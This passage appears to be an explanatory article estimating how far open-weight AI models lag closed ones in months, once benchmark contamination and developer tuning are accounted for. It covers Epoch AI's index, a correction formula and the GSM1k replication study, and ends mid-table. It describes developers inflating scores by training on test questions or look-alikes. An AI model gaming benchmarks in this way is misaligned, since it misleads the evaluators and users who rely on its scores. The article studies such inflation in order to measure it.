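# How far open-weight AI models lag closed ones once benchmark contamination is taken into account

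## Open-weight models, leaked test questions and a gap counted in months

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or a partner's. The best closed models are ahead of the best open-weight ones, and researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Most estimates are a few months, but they depend on test scores, and different scores can give very different lags. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about two months behind by its developer's figures and about eight by those of CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One possible reason for such a difference is that some models were trained on the test questions or similar ones. How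 much longer would the lag be if scores measured only the ability that carries over to new questions?

The size of the lag matters because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and shut accounts, but can do none of this with a copy running on someone else's machine. The lag is therefore roughly the warning time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and becoming available to anyone in an open-weight one. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. A lag of two months rather than eight would give defenders less time to prepare for the next such capability. The lag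 also matters to companies that want to save money by switching to an open-weight model. Mozilla tells such companies in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models have caught up on capability and price, a judgment that relies on published scores.

### The models and their makers

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model without asking permission, but "open source" normally means more than that. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can download every parameter of such a model but cannot search its training data for test questions. Closed developers also keep their data private, so the evidence on leaked questions has to be indirect for nearly all the leading models, open or closed.

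In early December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the highest-scoring American one was Amazon's Ergo, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). DeepSeek and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, are also strong Chinese developers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models. In an October ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google came next.

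Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run the largest ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, which a company or government can manage but most hobbyists can't.

### How a score can rise without the ability

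A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with rules for marking the answers and adding up the marks. For example, an imaginary benchmark might include this grade-school problem: "Mira fills 6 boxes with 14 candles each, then gives away 19 candles. How many does she have left?" The answer is 65. The benchmark's makers hope that a correct answer indicates that a model can multiply and then subtract, but a model can also get it right without that skill.

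The crudest way is for the question to sit word for word in the training data, perhaps because somebody posted the benchmark with its answer key. The model can then produce 65 from memory, and may fail if the 14 becomes a 17. Something like this seems to have happened to an early closed model. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, an example that Truong, Wang and colleagues cite in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*

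Now suppose that the training data contains this instead: "A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 19. How many rolls remain?" A filter that deletes training text sharing long runs of words with the test will not remove it, yet a model that learns to solve the baker's problem has learned to solve Mira's. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call this a "semantic duplicate", a training example with the same logical structure as a test item, whatever its wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. One pair they found is two short programs that flatten a nested list using different variable names and methods. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) uses a broader category that also includes fragments of solutions, forum discussions and synthetic text generated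 by another model. From here on, "contamination" means the presence of a benchmark's questions or close equivalents in a model's training data.

A developer can also raise the score without any such text in the data. For example, its engineers might train five versions of a model, run each on the benchmark and release the one that scores highest. Or they might notice that the marking program accepts "65" but rejects "65 candles", and train the model to end every answer with a bare number. The score rises without any improvement in the model's arithmetic. This is called benchmark tuning, which means steering development toward a benchmark's score without necessarily training on its questions. It need not be meant to deceive, since engineers need some way to measure whether a change helped.

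The border between tuning and contamination is blurry. If the engineers see that the model does badly on two-step problems and generate ten thousand of them for training, many will be semantic duplicates of Mira's problem, but a schoolteacher would also call them practice. For the lag, it matters whether the gain carries over to new questions of the same kind. Score inflation is the part of a score that comes from contamination or tuning and does not carry over. This definition is still imprecise, because "the same kind" can be quite narrow. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of some of a benchmark's items and found that scores could also rise on its other items, while mostly staying flat on related benchmarks. A new test that closely copies an old one may therefore miss some of the inflation.

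### Public, semi-private and private benchmarks

The obvious defence is to keep the questions secret. The makers of a private benchmark, unlike those of a public one, do not publish their questions. A semi-private benchmark's questions are also unpublished, but some outside parties, such as model providers, have received them.

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, describes three sets in its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*: a public set for anyone to practise on, a semi-private set for testing the leading commercial models, and a private set that only a few trusted parties can see.

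The leading models get the semi-private set because a closed model runs on its developer's computers, and an evaluator can't test it without sending the questions there. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test, where students forget most of the questions. A company that serves a model receives the full text of each question and can log it and train on it later. Evaluators mostly rely on contracts to prevent this. The ARC Prize Foundation requires providers to agree to retain no data, but concedes that some leakage is possible over time. It releases a new version of the puzzles about once a year and watches the difference between public and semi-private scores, because a shrinking difference can be a sign that the hidden set has leaked. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic attached a data-retention requirement to Claude Fable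 5, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model.

Open-weight models avoid this problem, at least in principle. The evaluator can run them on machines of its choosing, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the developer never receives the questions. Leaks through testing should therefore help closed models more than open ones, which would make the lag look longer than it is. But the developer does receive the questions if the evaluator uses the developer's service for convenience.

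A model can also be well prepared for private test questions that have never leaked. If the private questions closely resemble published ones, training on the published ones prepares the model for both. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) think this has happened to the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Their evidence comes from a test of Google's closed model Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test presents each grid as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the colour code ARC uses. It must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues could not determine whether Google had done this on purpose, or how much it raised the score.

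Outsiders can't check private tests. Truong and colleagues worry in particular about test makers that also sell services to the companies they rank. They propose keeping the questions secret but publishing everything about how the test was designed and validated.

### Counting the gap in points and in months

The open frontier is the best score any open-weight model has reached by a given date, and the closed frontier is the best score any closed model has reached by then. The score gap is the difference between the two on the same day. In Artificial Analysis's October ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, a score gap of 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were due eight days later.

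A gap in points is hard to interpret, since 12 points on one test may represent a much bigger difference in ability than 12 on another. Months are easier to grasp, and researchers can compare them across tests. Epoch AI gives both for January to May 2026. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale fitted to scores on many benchmarks, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points, or four months, behind closed ones.

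A made-up example shows how the two measures relate.

| Model | Kind | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed A | closed | 1 January | 40 |
| Closed B | closed | 1 April | 50 |
| Closed C | closed | 1 July | 60 |
| Open X | open-weight | 1 September | 50 |

On 1 September the closed frontier is at 60 and the open frontier at 50, so the score gap is 10 points. The first closed model to reach Open X's score was Closed B, released five months earlier, so the lag is five months.

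The backward-looking lag is the age of the first closed model to reach the score of today's best open-weight model. Raschka calculates it for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. The first closed model to have reached its score, Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days old that day. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so two estimates made a month apart can differ by a month for that reason alone. Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October, and using that date instead of the date the weights were published would reduce the 64 days to 52. Raschka also points out that the companies may have had models at these levels earlier without releasing them.

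The forward-looking lag is the time from the release of today's best closed model until an open-weight model equals it. In the table, the best closed model is Closed C, which scores 60. On 1 September it has been out for two months without being matched, so the lag is at least two months. If the earlier delay of five months repeats itself, an open-weight model will match it on 1 December. People who worry about a new capability usually want this number, but it is a forecast. The five months between Closed B and Open X will be a poor guide if closed developers have sped up since April or open ones have run short of computing power. Published figures are mostly backward-looking because those can be measured.

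### Why only the difference in inflation matters

The true lag can equal the measured one even if open-weight models have inflated scores. Suppose every score in the table contains 10 points of inflation. The true scores are then 30, 40 and 50 for the closed models and 40 for Open X. Open X still equals Closed B, so the lag is still five months.

Now suppose that only Open X's score is inflated, again by 10 points. Its true score is 40, which matches Closed A's, so the lag is eight months. If only the closed models' scores are inflated instead, Open X really matches Closed C, and the lag shrinks to two months.

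If the open-weight and closed models' scores are inflated by similar amounts, the inflation largely cancels. The measured lag is biased when one score is inflated more than the other. Showing that an open-weight model had test questions in its training data is therefore not enough to show that the lag is understated. The closed model must also have had fewer of them, or gained less from them. GPT-4's results on old contest problems and Gemini's knowledge of ARC's colours are reasons not to assume this.

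The cancellation is only approximate, because a model that already scores 95% has much less room for inflation than one at 60%. Timing also matters. The backward-looking lag compares a new open-weight model with an older closed one, and a public benchmark's questions spread across the web over time. Copies and paraphrases of the test had about five months longer to accumulate before Open X was trained than before Closed B was. Even if open and closed developers filtered their data with equal care, the newer model's score could be more inflated, which would make the measured lag too short.

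## Lag estimates from published scores, and how inflated scores would change them

We need evidence to tell whether open-weight models' scores are more inflated than closed models', but working out how a given amount of extra inflation would change the lag is mostly arithmetic. That calculation requires a common scale, a rule for when one model has caught up with another, and the speed at which closed models are improving. Researchers choose these differently, and their estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two months to about six before any correction for contamination. Epoch AI's estimate is the easiest to work with because it comes with a table of scores and release dates, so anyone can subtract two points from a model's score and look up how its lag changes.

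### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Once the best models score near 100% on a test, it can no longer separate them, but a test hard enough to separate them gives every older model a score near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking tests through the models that were run on them. Suppose an old model was run on tests A and B, a newer one on B and C, and the newest on C and D. The oldest and newest models have no test in common, but the middle one can be compared with the oldest on B and with the newest on C.

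The statistical method behind the index is item response theory (IRT), which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from who solved what. In the ECI, whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Each model has one number, its ability, and each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

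A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1, a model with ability 130 should score 12% and one with ability 160 should score 73%. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values whose predicted scores come closest to the recorded ones, so no one sets the difficulties by hand.

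The resulting scores have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point difference should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. If that still held in 2026, a model eight points ahead could complete tasks about three times as long.

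A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own runs, some from independent leaderboards and some from developers. Developers can report only the results that make their models look good, and Epoch AI relies on the other two sources to reduce this bias, since they report scores whether good or bad. But an independent run on a public benchmark doesn't protect against contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will score just as well whoever runs the test.

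If a benchmark leaks and every model gains ten percentage points on it, the index rates the benchmark as easier than it really is, and the models' estimated abilities barely change. Inflation should therefore largely cancel out when it is similar for open-weight and closed models. If only some models gain, no single difficulty rating fits all of them, and part of the gain raises those models' estimated abilities. Epoch AI warns in its description of the index that there is some evidence that open-weight models are optimised for benchmarks more aggressively, so the gap could be larger than the ECI estimate.

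The same curve shows how much cheating or innocent practice would have to inflate a model's scores to move the index. Near the middle of the imaginary benchmark, one ECI point corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points, so a model would need about five extra percentage points on every benchmark it took to add two points to its ECI. If only a quarter of its benchmarks had leaked, and all counted equally, it would need nearly 20 extra percentage points on each leaked one. Real benchmarks have different slopes, so these conversions are rough, but they help in judging evidence reported in percentage points on a single test.

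### From scores to months

Epoch AI's most recent general estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each of those 148 days, it takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model so far, open or closed, was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the number of days since that date, and the published figure is the average over the whole period.

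To decide whether an earlier frontier model is "not significantly better" than an open-weight one, Epoch AI uses bootstrap resampling, which shows how much a result depends on the particular data used. It draws scores at random from its full collection, putting each one back after drawing it, so the new collection repeats some scores and omits others. It then refits the index to the new collection and repeats the process with fresh draws, getting slightly different ability estimates each time. Epoch AI compares the two models within each repetition because a single draw can raise or lower both estimates together. It counts the open-weight model as having caught up if that model has the higher estimated ability in at least 5% of the repetitions.

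This rule is generous, since an open-weight model can lose 94 comparisons out of 100 and still count as level. It also favors models for which Epoch AI has few scores, because their estimated abilities vary more between repetitions, which makes it easier to win 5% of the time.

Counting an open model as level with a closed one shortens the lag in another way, because Epoch AI's procedure measures the lag from the date closed models move past the shared score. The imaginary Open X, for example, scored 50 on 1 September. Closed models first reached 50 on 1 April, five months earlier, but none scored higher until Closed C came out on 1 July, so the procedure would give a lag of two months. Exact ties are rare in real data, but the 5% rule counts many close scores as ties.

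Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months, or six months if the open-weight model's central estimate has to be strictly higher than the closed model's. The average score gap is 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The same data can make open-weight models look four, six or more than eight months behind. The largest figure comes from comparing two releases at either end of a series of jumps in the top score. When a closed model first passes an open-weight model's score, it usually does so by a margin, which adds to the score gap but not to the lag. Four months is roughly how long closed models have been ahead beyond reasonable statistical doubt. Six months seems a better estimate of how long ago a closed model was probably as good, because the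 5% rule resolves every doubt in the open model's favour. The four-month headline figure is therefore somewhat short even if no scores are inflated.

Epoch AI had published a shorter estimate in October 2025. It put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or more precisely 3.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The older interval for the lag includes the newer estimate, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two, from averaging the delay over levels of ability to averaging it over days. The one-month difference between the estimates therefore doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind.

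The lag also varied widely around either average. DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model from May 2024, came within a point of GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. A couple of months later, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap opened again when OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

In November 2024, before it had the index, Epoch AI put the lag at about a year. Its later figure of three months is an average over a period that overlaps the earlier report's by nearly two years, so much of the drop must come from the change of measure rather than from open models catching up. Open models did take about a year to reach GPT-4, but that figure doesn't describe the lag in the summer of 2024 well.

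Epoch AI gives two reasons why its 2026 estimate may still understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, for example, puts the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 on private ones. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and correcting scores for contamination would not account for those unreleased models.

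Missing scores can have the opposite effect and make the gap look too large. A new open-weight model doesn't affect the index until someone has run it on four benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked too large for this reason, since the best open-weight model with a score was still DeepSeek's R1 from May. In the later table, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released in July 2025 scores 3.6 points above R1, which supports the warning.

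### Shorter lags from other indexes

Several writers have computed lags from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses scores collected on 17 June 2026 and selects the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that outscored every earlier open-weight model. It defines each model's lag as the number of months between its release and that of the first closed model with at least the same score. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI placed about eight months behind. The best open-weight model in June, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

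These lags are shorter than Epoch AI's partly because they are measured on the day a model is released, when its lag is smallest. Epoch AI's average also includes the wait until the next good open-weight model. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, also based on Artificial Analysis scores, includes about a month of this waiting. On the same date, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a company that will not use a Chinese model faces a lag of almost six months, nearly twice the usual headline figure.

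The choice of index can matter even more than the choice of date. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, which gives it a lag of 9.8 months. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 is six points above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to reach its level were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released three and a half months before it. One possible reason for the difference is that the version of the Artificial Analysis index used here consists of tests that are hard for today's models. Older models get low scores on it, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* acknowledges that the order of the earliest ones is noisy. It leaves out one early model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked that model above open-weight models that were clearly stronger at the time. The two indexes disagree by six months about a single model, and differential inflation may have nothing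 to do with it.

Scores for new models can also be unstable. Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on the day Moonshot unveiled it, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The firm's ranking later in October had it at 46. If the model had scored 55 in that ranking, Raschka could not have counted its lag from the release of Fable 5.1, because it would have been ahead of Fable 5.1.

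### Does the catch-up time halve?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to the period in which people cared about it. They therefore divide the history of language models into three eras and use a separate set of benchmarks for each, rather than a single scale. Within an era, they set the best result to 100, score the other models relative to it, and take a plain average as the composite score. Most of the results come from their own runs, with the open-weight models served as they would have been at release.

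Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models took to catch the closed model that began each era. The first era's tests were simple, such as grade-school maths and short programming problems. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on these against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind it, and an updated R1 caught up in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. Cloutier and colleagues start the third era, that of agents (models that carry out long tasks such as writing software), with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each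 era.

Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the lag in the last one depends on which closed model it is measured from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and a drop from eight and a half months to six is not a halving. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent, which is a reasonable basis for dating an era but an awkward one for measuring a lag in scores. On the ECI, Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, slightly below GPT-5, which had come out in August, so it did not raise the closed frontier. Measured from August, open-weight models took about eight months to reach that level, roughly as long as in the era before.

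Cloutier and colleagues warn that a developer can easily raise its scores on public benchmarks by building many training environments that closely mimic the benchmarks' tasks. They prefer newer benchmarks for the agentic era to limit memorisation. This helps against leaked answers but much less against imitation, since a developer can start building look-alike tasks as soon as a benchmark appears. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores above the closed model Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work at SemiAnalysis. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the gap between benchmarks and real work. Extra inflation in Kimi K3's score would produce the same mismatch, but so would a benchmark that measures the wrong skills.

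They also consider whether safety testing has artificially shortened the lag by delaying closed models. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, the wait before the release of Fable was 114 days. So the delay is real, but it already existed in 2023 and was, if anything, longer then. Dating closed models by the end of training would add months to the lag in every era.

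### What a point of inflation is worth

All of these lags use scores as they stand. To correct them, suppose that the closed frontier's true ability rises by r points a month. An open-weight model comes out today, and its score is its true ability plus some inflation. The usual calculation looks for the closed model with the same score. That closed model's score also contains some inflation, perhaps less. If so, its true ability is higher than the open-weight model's, and the difference is exactly the differential inflation, the open-weight model's inflation minus the closed model's. Closed models must have passed the open-weight model's true ability earlier, by as long as it takes the frontier to rise that many points. Therefore:

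true lag = measured lag + differential inflation / r

Two models in Epoch AI's table give a value for r. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0, and GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, scored 158.2. That is 8.2 points in eight and a half months, or about one point a month, so each point of differential inflation hides about one month of lag. The closed frontier improved faster between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5, gaining 20 points in thirteen and a half months, or about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, a point of differential inflation hides only about three weeks of lag. The same amount of inflation therefore hides more lag when closed models are improving slowly.

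Epoch AI's estimated lag would double from four months to eight if open-weight models' scores were inflated by four points more than closed models' scores, which is half of the whole score gap. On the imaginary benchmark from earlier, that means ten percentage points of extra inflation on every test in the index. Doubling the lag would therefore take large and widespread inflation, but adding a month or two would take only 2.5 to 5 percentage points per test.

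In the formula, r should be the growth of true ability, but Epoch AI's table gives only the growth of scores. If newer closed models have more inflated scores than older ones, part of the measured growth is not real, and the correction is too small. For instance, if growing inflation accounted for 0.2 of the one point a month, true ability would be rising by 0.8 points a month, and each point of differential inflation would hide 1.25 months of lag.

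### Taking two points off Kimi K2.6

The formula also treats the closed frontier as a straight slope. In reality it is a staircase that rises only when somebody releases a better model, and a small correction can either change nothing or push an open-weight model down a whole step. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows both. Its ECI is 151.6. Here is what happens to its lag if its true score was lower or higher, using the central estimates in Epoch AI's table:

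| Change to the score | Resulting score | First closed model at that level | Release of that model | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points up | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| none | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| 1.5 points down | 150.1 | GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
| 2 points down | 149.6 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
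| 4 points down | 147.6 | o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 10.3 months |

Kimi K2.6's published score is higher than that of every closed model released before Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, so Kimi's lag is five months. If its score were two points lower, it would fall below GPT-5 and the lag would jump to 8.4 months. The straight-line formula would add only two months. The jump is larger because the closed frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025. Of the closed models from that period that Epoch AI scored, only GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5, by 0.2 points, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower.

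In the table, subtracting two points from the model's score adds 3.4 months to the estimated lag, while adding two points shortens it by less than one month. Once the score falls below GPT-5's, it can drop nearly two more points before the estimate changes again, when it falls below the score of OpenAI's o3-pro.

The two points are an illustration, not an estimate of Kimi K2.6's inflation. They are also well within the uncertainty of its score, which Epoch AI puts between 148.4 and 159.3. Even if Moonshot's training data contained no test questions, the model's true score could be below GPT-5's or far above Gemini 3 Pro's. Scores also shift when Epoch AI refits the index with new data. The same May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.6 in the October 2025 table and 142.2 in the 2026 table.

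This uncertainty does not include inflation, however wide the interval. Bootstrap resampling shows how much the score would vary with a different draw of the same results, so if most of those results are inflated, nearly every draw will be too. A wider interval can be a sign that a few benchmarks have leaked, because draws without them give the model a lower ability. But a model that really is better at some subjects than others would show the same pattern.

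The lag estimate for Kimi K2.6's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, is even more sensitive to small changes in score. Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026 with a score of 148.2, less than a tenth of a point above o3-pro. On central estimates, GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach that level, which puts Kimi K2.5's lag at 5.7 months. If Kimi K2.5 had scored a tenth of a point lower, o3-pro would have been the first, and the lag would have been 7.6 months. Nobody can measure a model to a tenth of a point, which is a good argument for a tolerance like Epoch AI's 5% rule, despite its bias, and for averaging over many days and models. Averaging partly evens out these jumps, so for open-weight models as a group, a month of lag per point is a better guide than the jumps of any single model.

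## New tests built to match old ones: the grade-school math replication

If contamination and tuning inflated open-weight models' scores by about five extra percentage points on every test in Epoch AI's index, the lag would be two months longer. One way to check for inflation that large is a fresh-set replication. Researchers build a new test that matches an old one in style and difficulty, with questions no model can have seen, and run the same models on both. If a model scores 80% on the old test and 74% on the new one, the six-point drop is an estimate of its score inflation.

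The estimate of inflation will be wrong if the new questions are harder or easier than the old ones. But if extra difficulty lowers the scores of an open-weight model and a closed one by two points each, both drops are two points too large, and the difference between them, the differential inflation, stays the same. A replication is therefore better for comparing the inflation of two models of similar strength than for measuring the inflation of either.

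In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI introduced GSM1k, a replication of GSM8k, the set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Neither test can rank today's leading models, but the study includes scores on both for more than 60 models, so readers can compare individual open and closed models of 2024.

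### Writing GSM8k again without AI

Each of Scale AI's hired writers saw three GSM8k problems and had to write a new one of similar difficulty, without using a chatbot or paraphrasing the examples. In one new problem, a street performer breaks three guitar strings a week at $3 each, and the solver must calculate the yearly cost. GSM8k's solutions tag each calculation, so the researchers could count the steps in every old problem and request new ones with the same mix of step counts.

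Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing its answer, and the researchers threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 got through this stage and 1,375 passed a final audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the old ones, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers discarded more problems until the answer sizes matched, leaving 1,205. The whole job cost about $180,000.

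To check the match, 19 people who had not written any of the problems tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from sets of five, with the other four taken from GSM8k. They earned a reward for choosing correctly. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine, so the new problems look very much like the old ones.

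The evidence on difficulty is weaker. Fourteen other annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8k and 4.36 on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8k, or perhaps slightly easier. But with so few people, the new problems could actually take a tenth longer to solve, and a timed exercise measures speed as much as accuracy. They also tested two old models whose training data predated GSM8k. Each scored about the same on both tests, but neither solved more than 6% of the problems on either, so a difference in difficulty would be hard to detect.

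### Drops of up to 8 points

The small open-weight model Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8.0 points, from 43.7% on GSM8k to 35.7% on GSM1k. Math-Shepherd, a version of the open-weight Mistral 7B trained further on math, lost 7.2 points, Microsoft's Phi-2 lost 6.3 and Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2. Since single results are noisy, Zhang and colleagues looked for model families in which nearly every size and version did worse on the new questions, a pattern they call systematic overfitting. The pattern was clearest in Phi and Mistral and weaker in Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama. Many frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, had almost no drop.

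All of those families are open-weight, apart from some of Mistral's models, but closed models could overfit too. Cohere's Command lost 6.5 points, more than Phi-2 did, and Mistral Medium lost 3.5, though neither performed close to the best closed models.

The largest drop was 13 points in the first preprint, from May 2024, and 8 points in the version Zhang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference. In the original runs, the testing software cut off every answer after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), before some models had finished their reasoning, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,000. They also reduced GSM1k from 1,250 problems to 1,205.

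The token limit was probably the more important change. GPT-4 has the same GSM8k score in both versions and its GSM1k score moved by only half a point, so the new selection of problems seems to have made little difference. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time, improved from 76.0% to 84.6% on GSM1k but only from 85.9% to 87.2% on GSM8k, so its drop between the two tests shrank from 9.9 points to 2.6. It isn't obvious why the tighter limit hurt this model more on the new problems, but most of its apparent overfitting disappeared when it had enough tokens to finish its answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct has identical figures in both versions, so Zhang and colleagues may not have rerun it. If they didn't, its 6.2-point drop could also be too large.

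### Had the models memorized GSM8k?

A drop could come from leaked questions or from benchmark tuning. To look for leaks, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k's test problems. A language model gives a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The researchers added up the logarithms of these probabilities and divided by the number of characters, c:

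average log-probability = (1/c) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Those that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the strength of the link is unclear. Zhang and colleagues write "Spearman's r² = 0.36" in their abstract, but in their analysis they give 0.36 as the rank correlation itself. An r² of 0.36 would mean a correlation of 0.6. Their p-value of 0.03 fits a correlation of 0.36 better, because a correlation of 0.6 across dozens of models would have a far smaller p-value. If the correlation is 0.36, the probabilities models assigned to GSM8k account for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of their drops.

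There are also exceptions. Of all the models in this comparison, the base version of Mixtral 8x22B assigned GSM8k the lowest probability and the Instruct version the highest, yet their drops were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned GSM8k a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring model passed on the reasoning needed for GSM8k even if the problems were never in the data. The Llemma models assigned the test high probabilities but had almost no drop, even though their developers found a few GSM8k problems in the published training data.

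Some models had probably memorized part of the test, but leaked questions don't explain all of the drops. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release, both of which would be benchmark tuning. This evidence doesn't show whether the leading closed models had seen GSM8k, because their developers generally don't let outsiders obtain the probabilities that the calculation needs.

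### The open and closed frontiers on new questions

The scores from Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how contamination affects the gap between open-weight and closed models, though they did not address that question themselves. Among models that scored above 70% on GSM8k, a cutoff that excludes most of the small ones, the average loss on the new test was 2.8 points for the 13 open-weight models and zero for the 15 closed ones. So in 2024, capable open-weight models had more inflated GSM8k scores than capable closed ones.

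But the lag compares only the best models, and these have much smaller drops. The leading ones on each side scored as follows:

| Model | Kind | GSM8k (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | closed | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | closed | 89.8 | 89.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | open-weight | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3 Medium (4k) | open-weight | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 |
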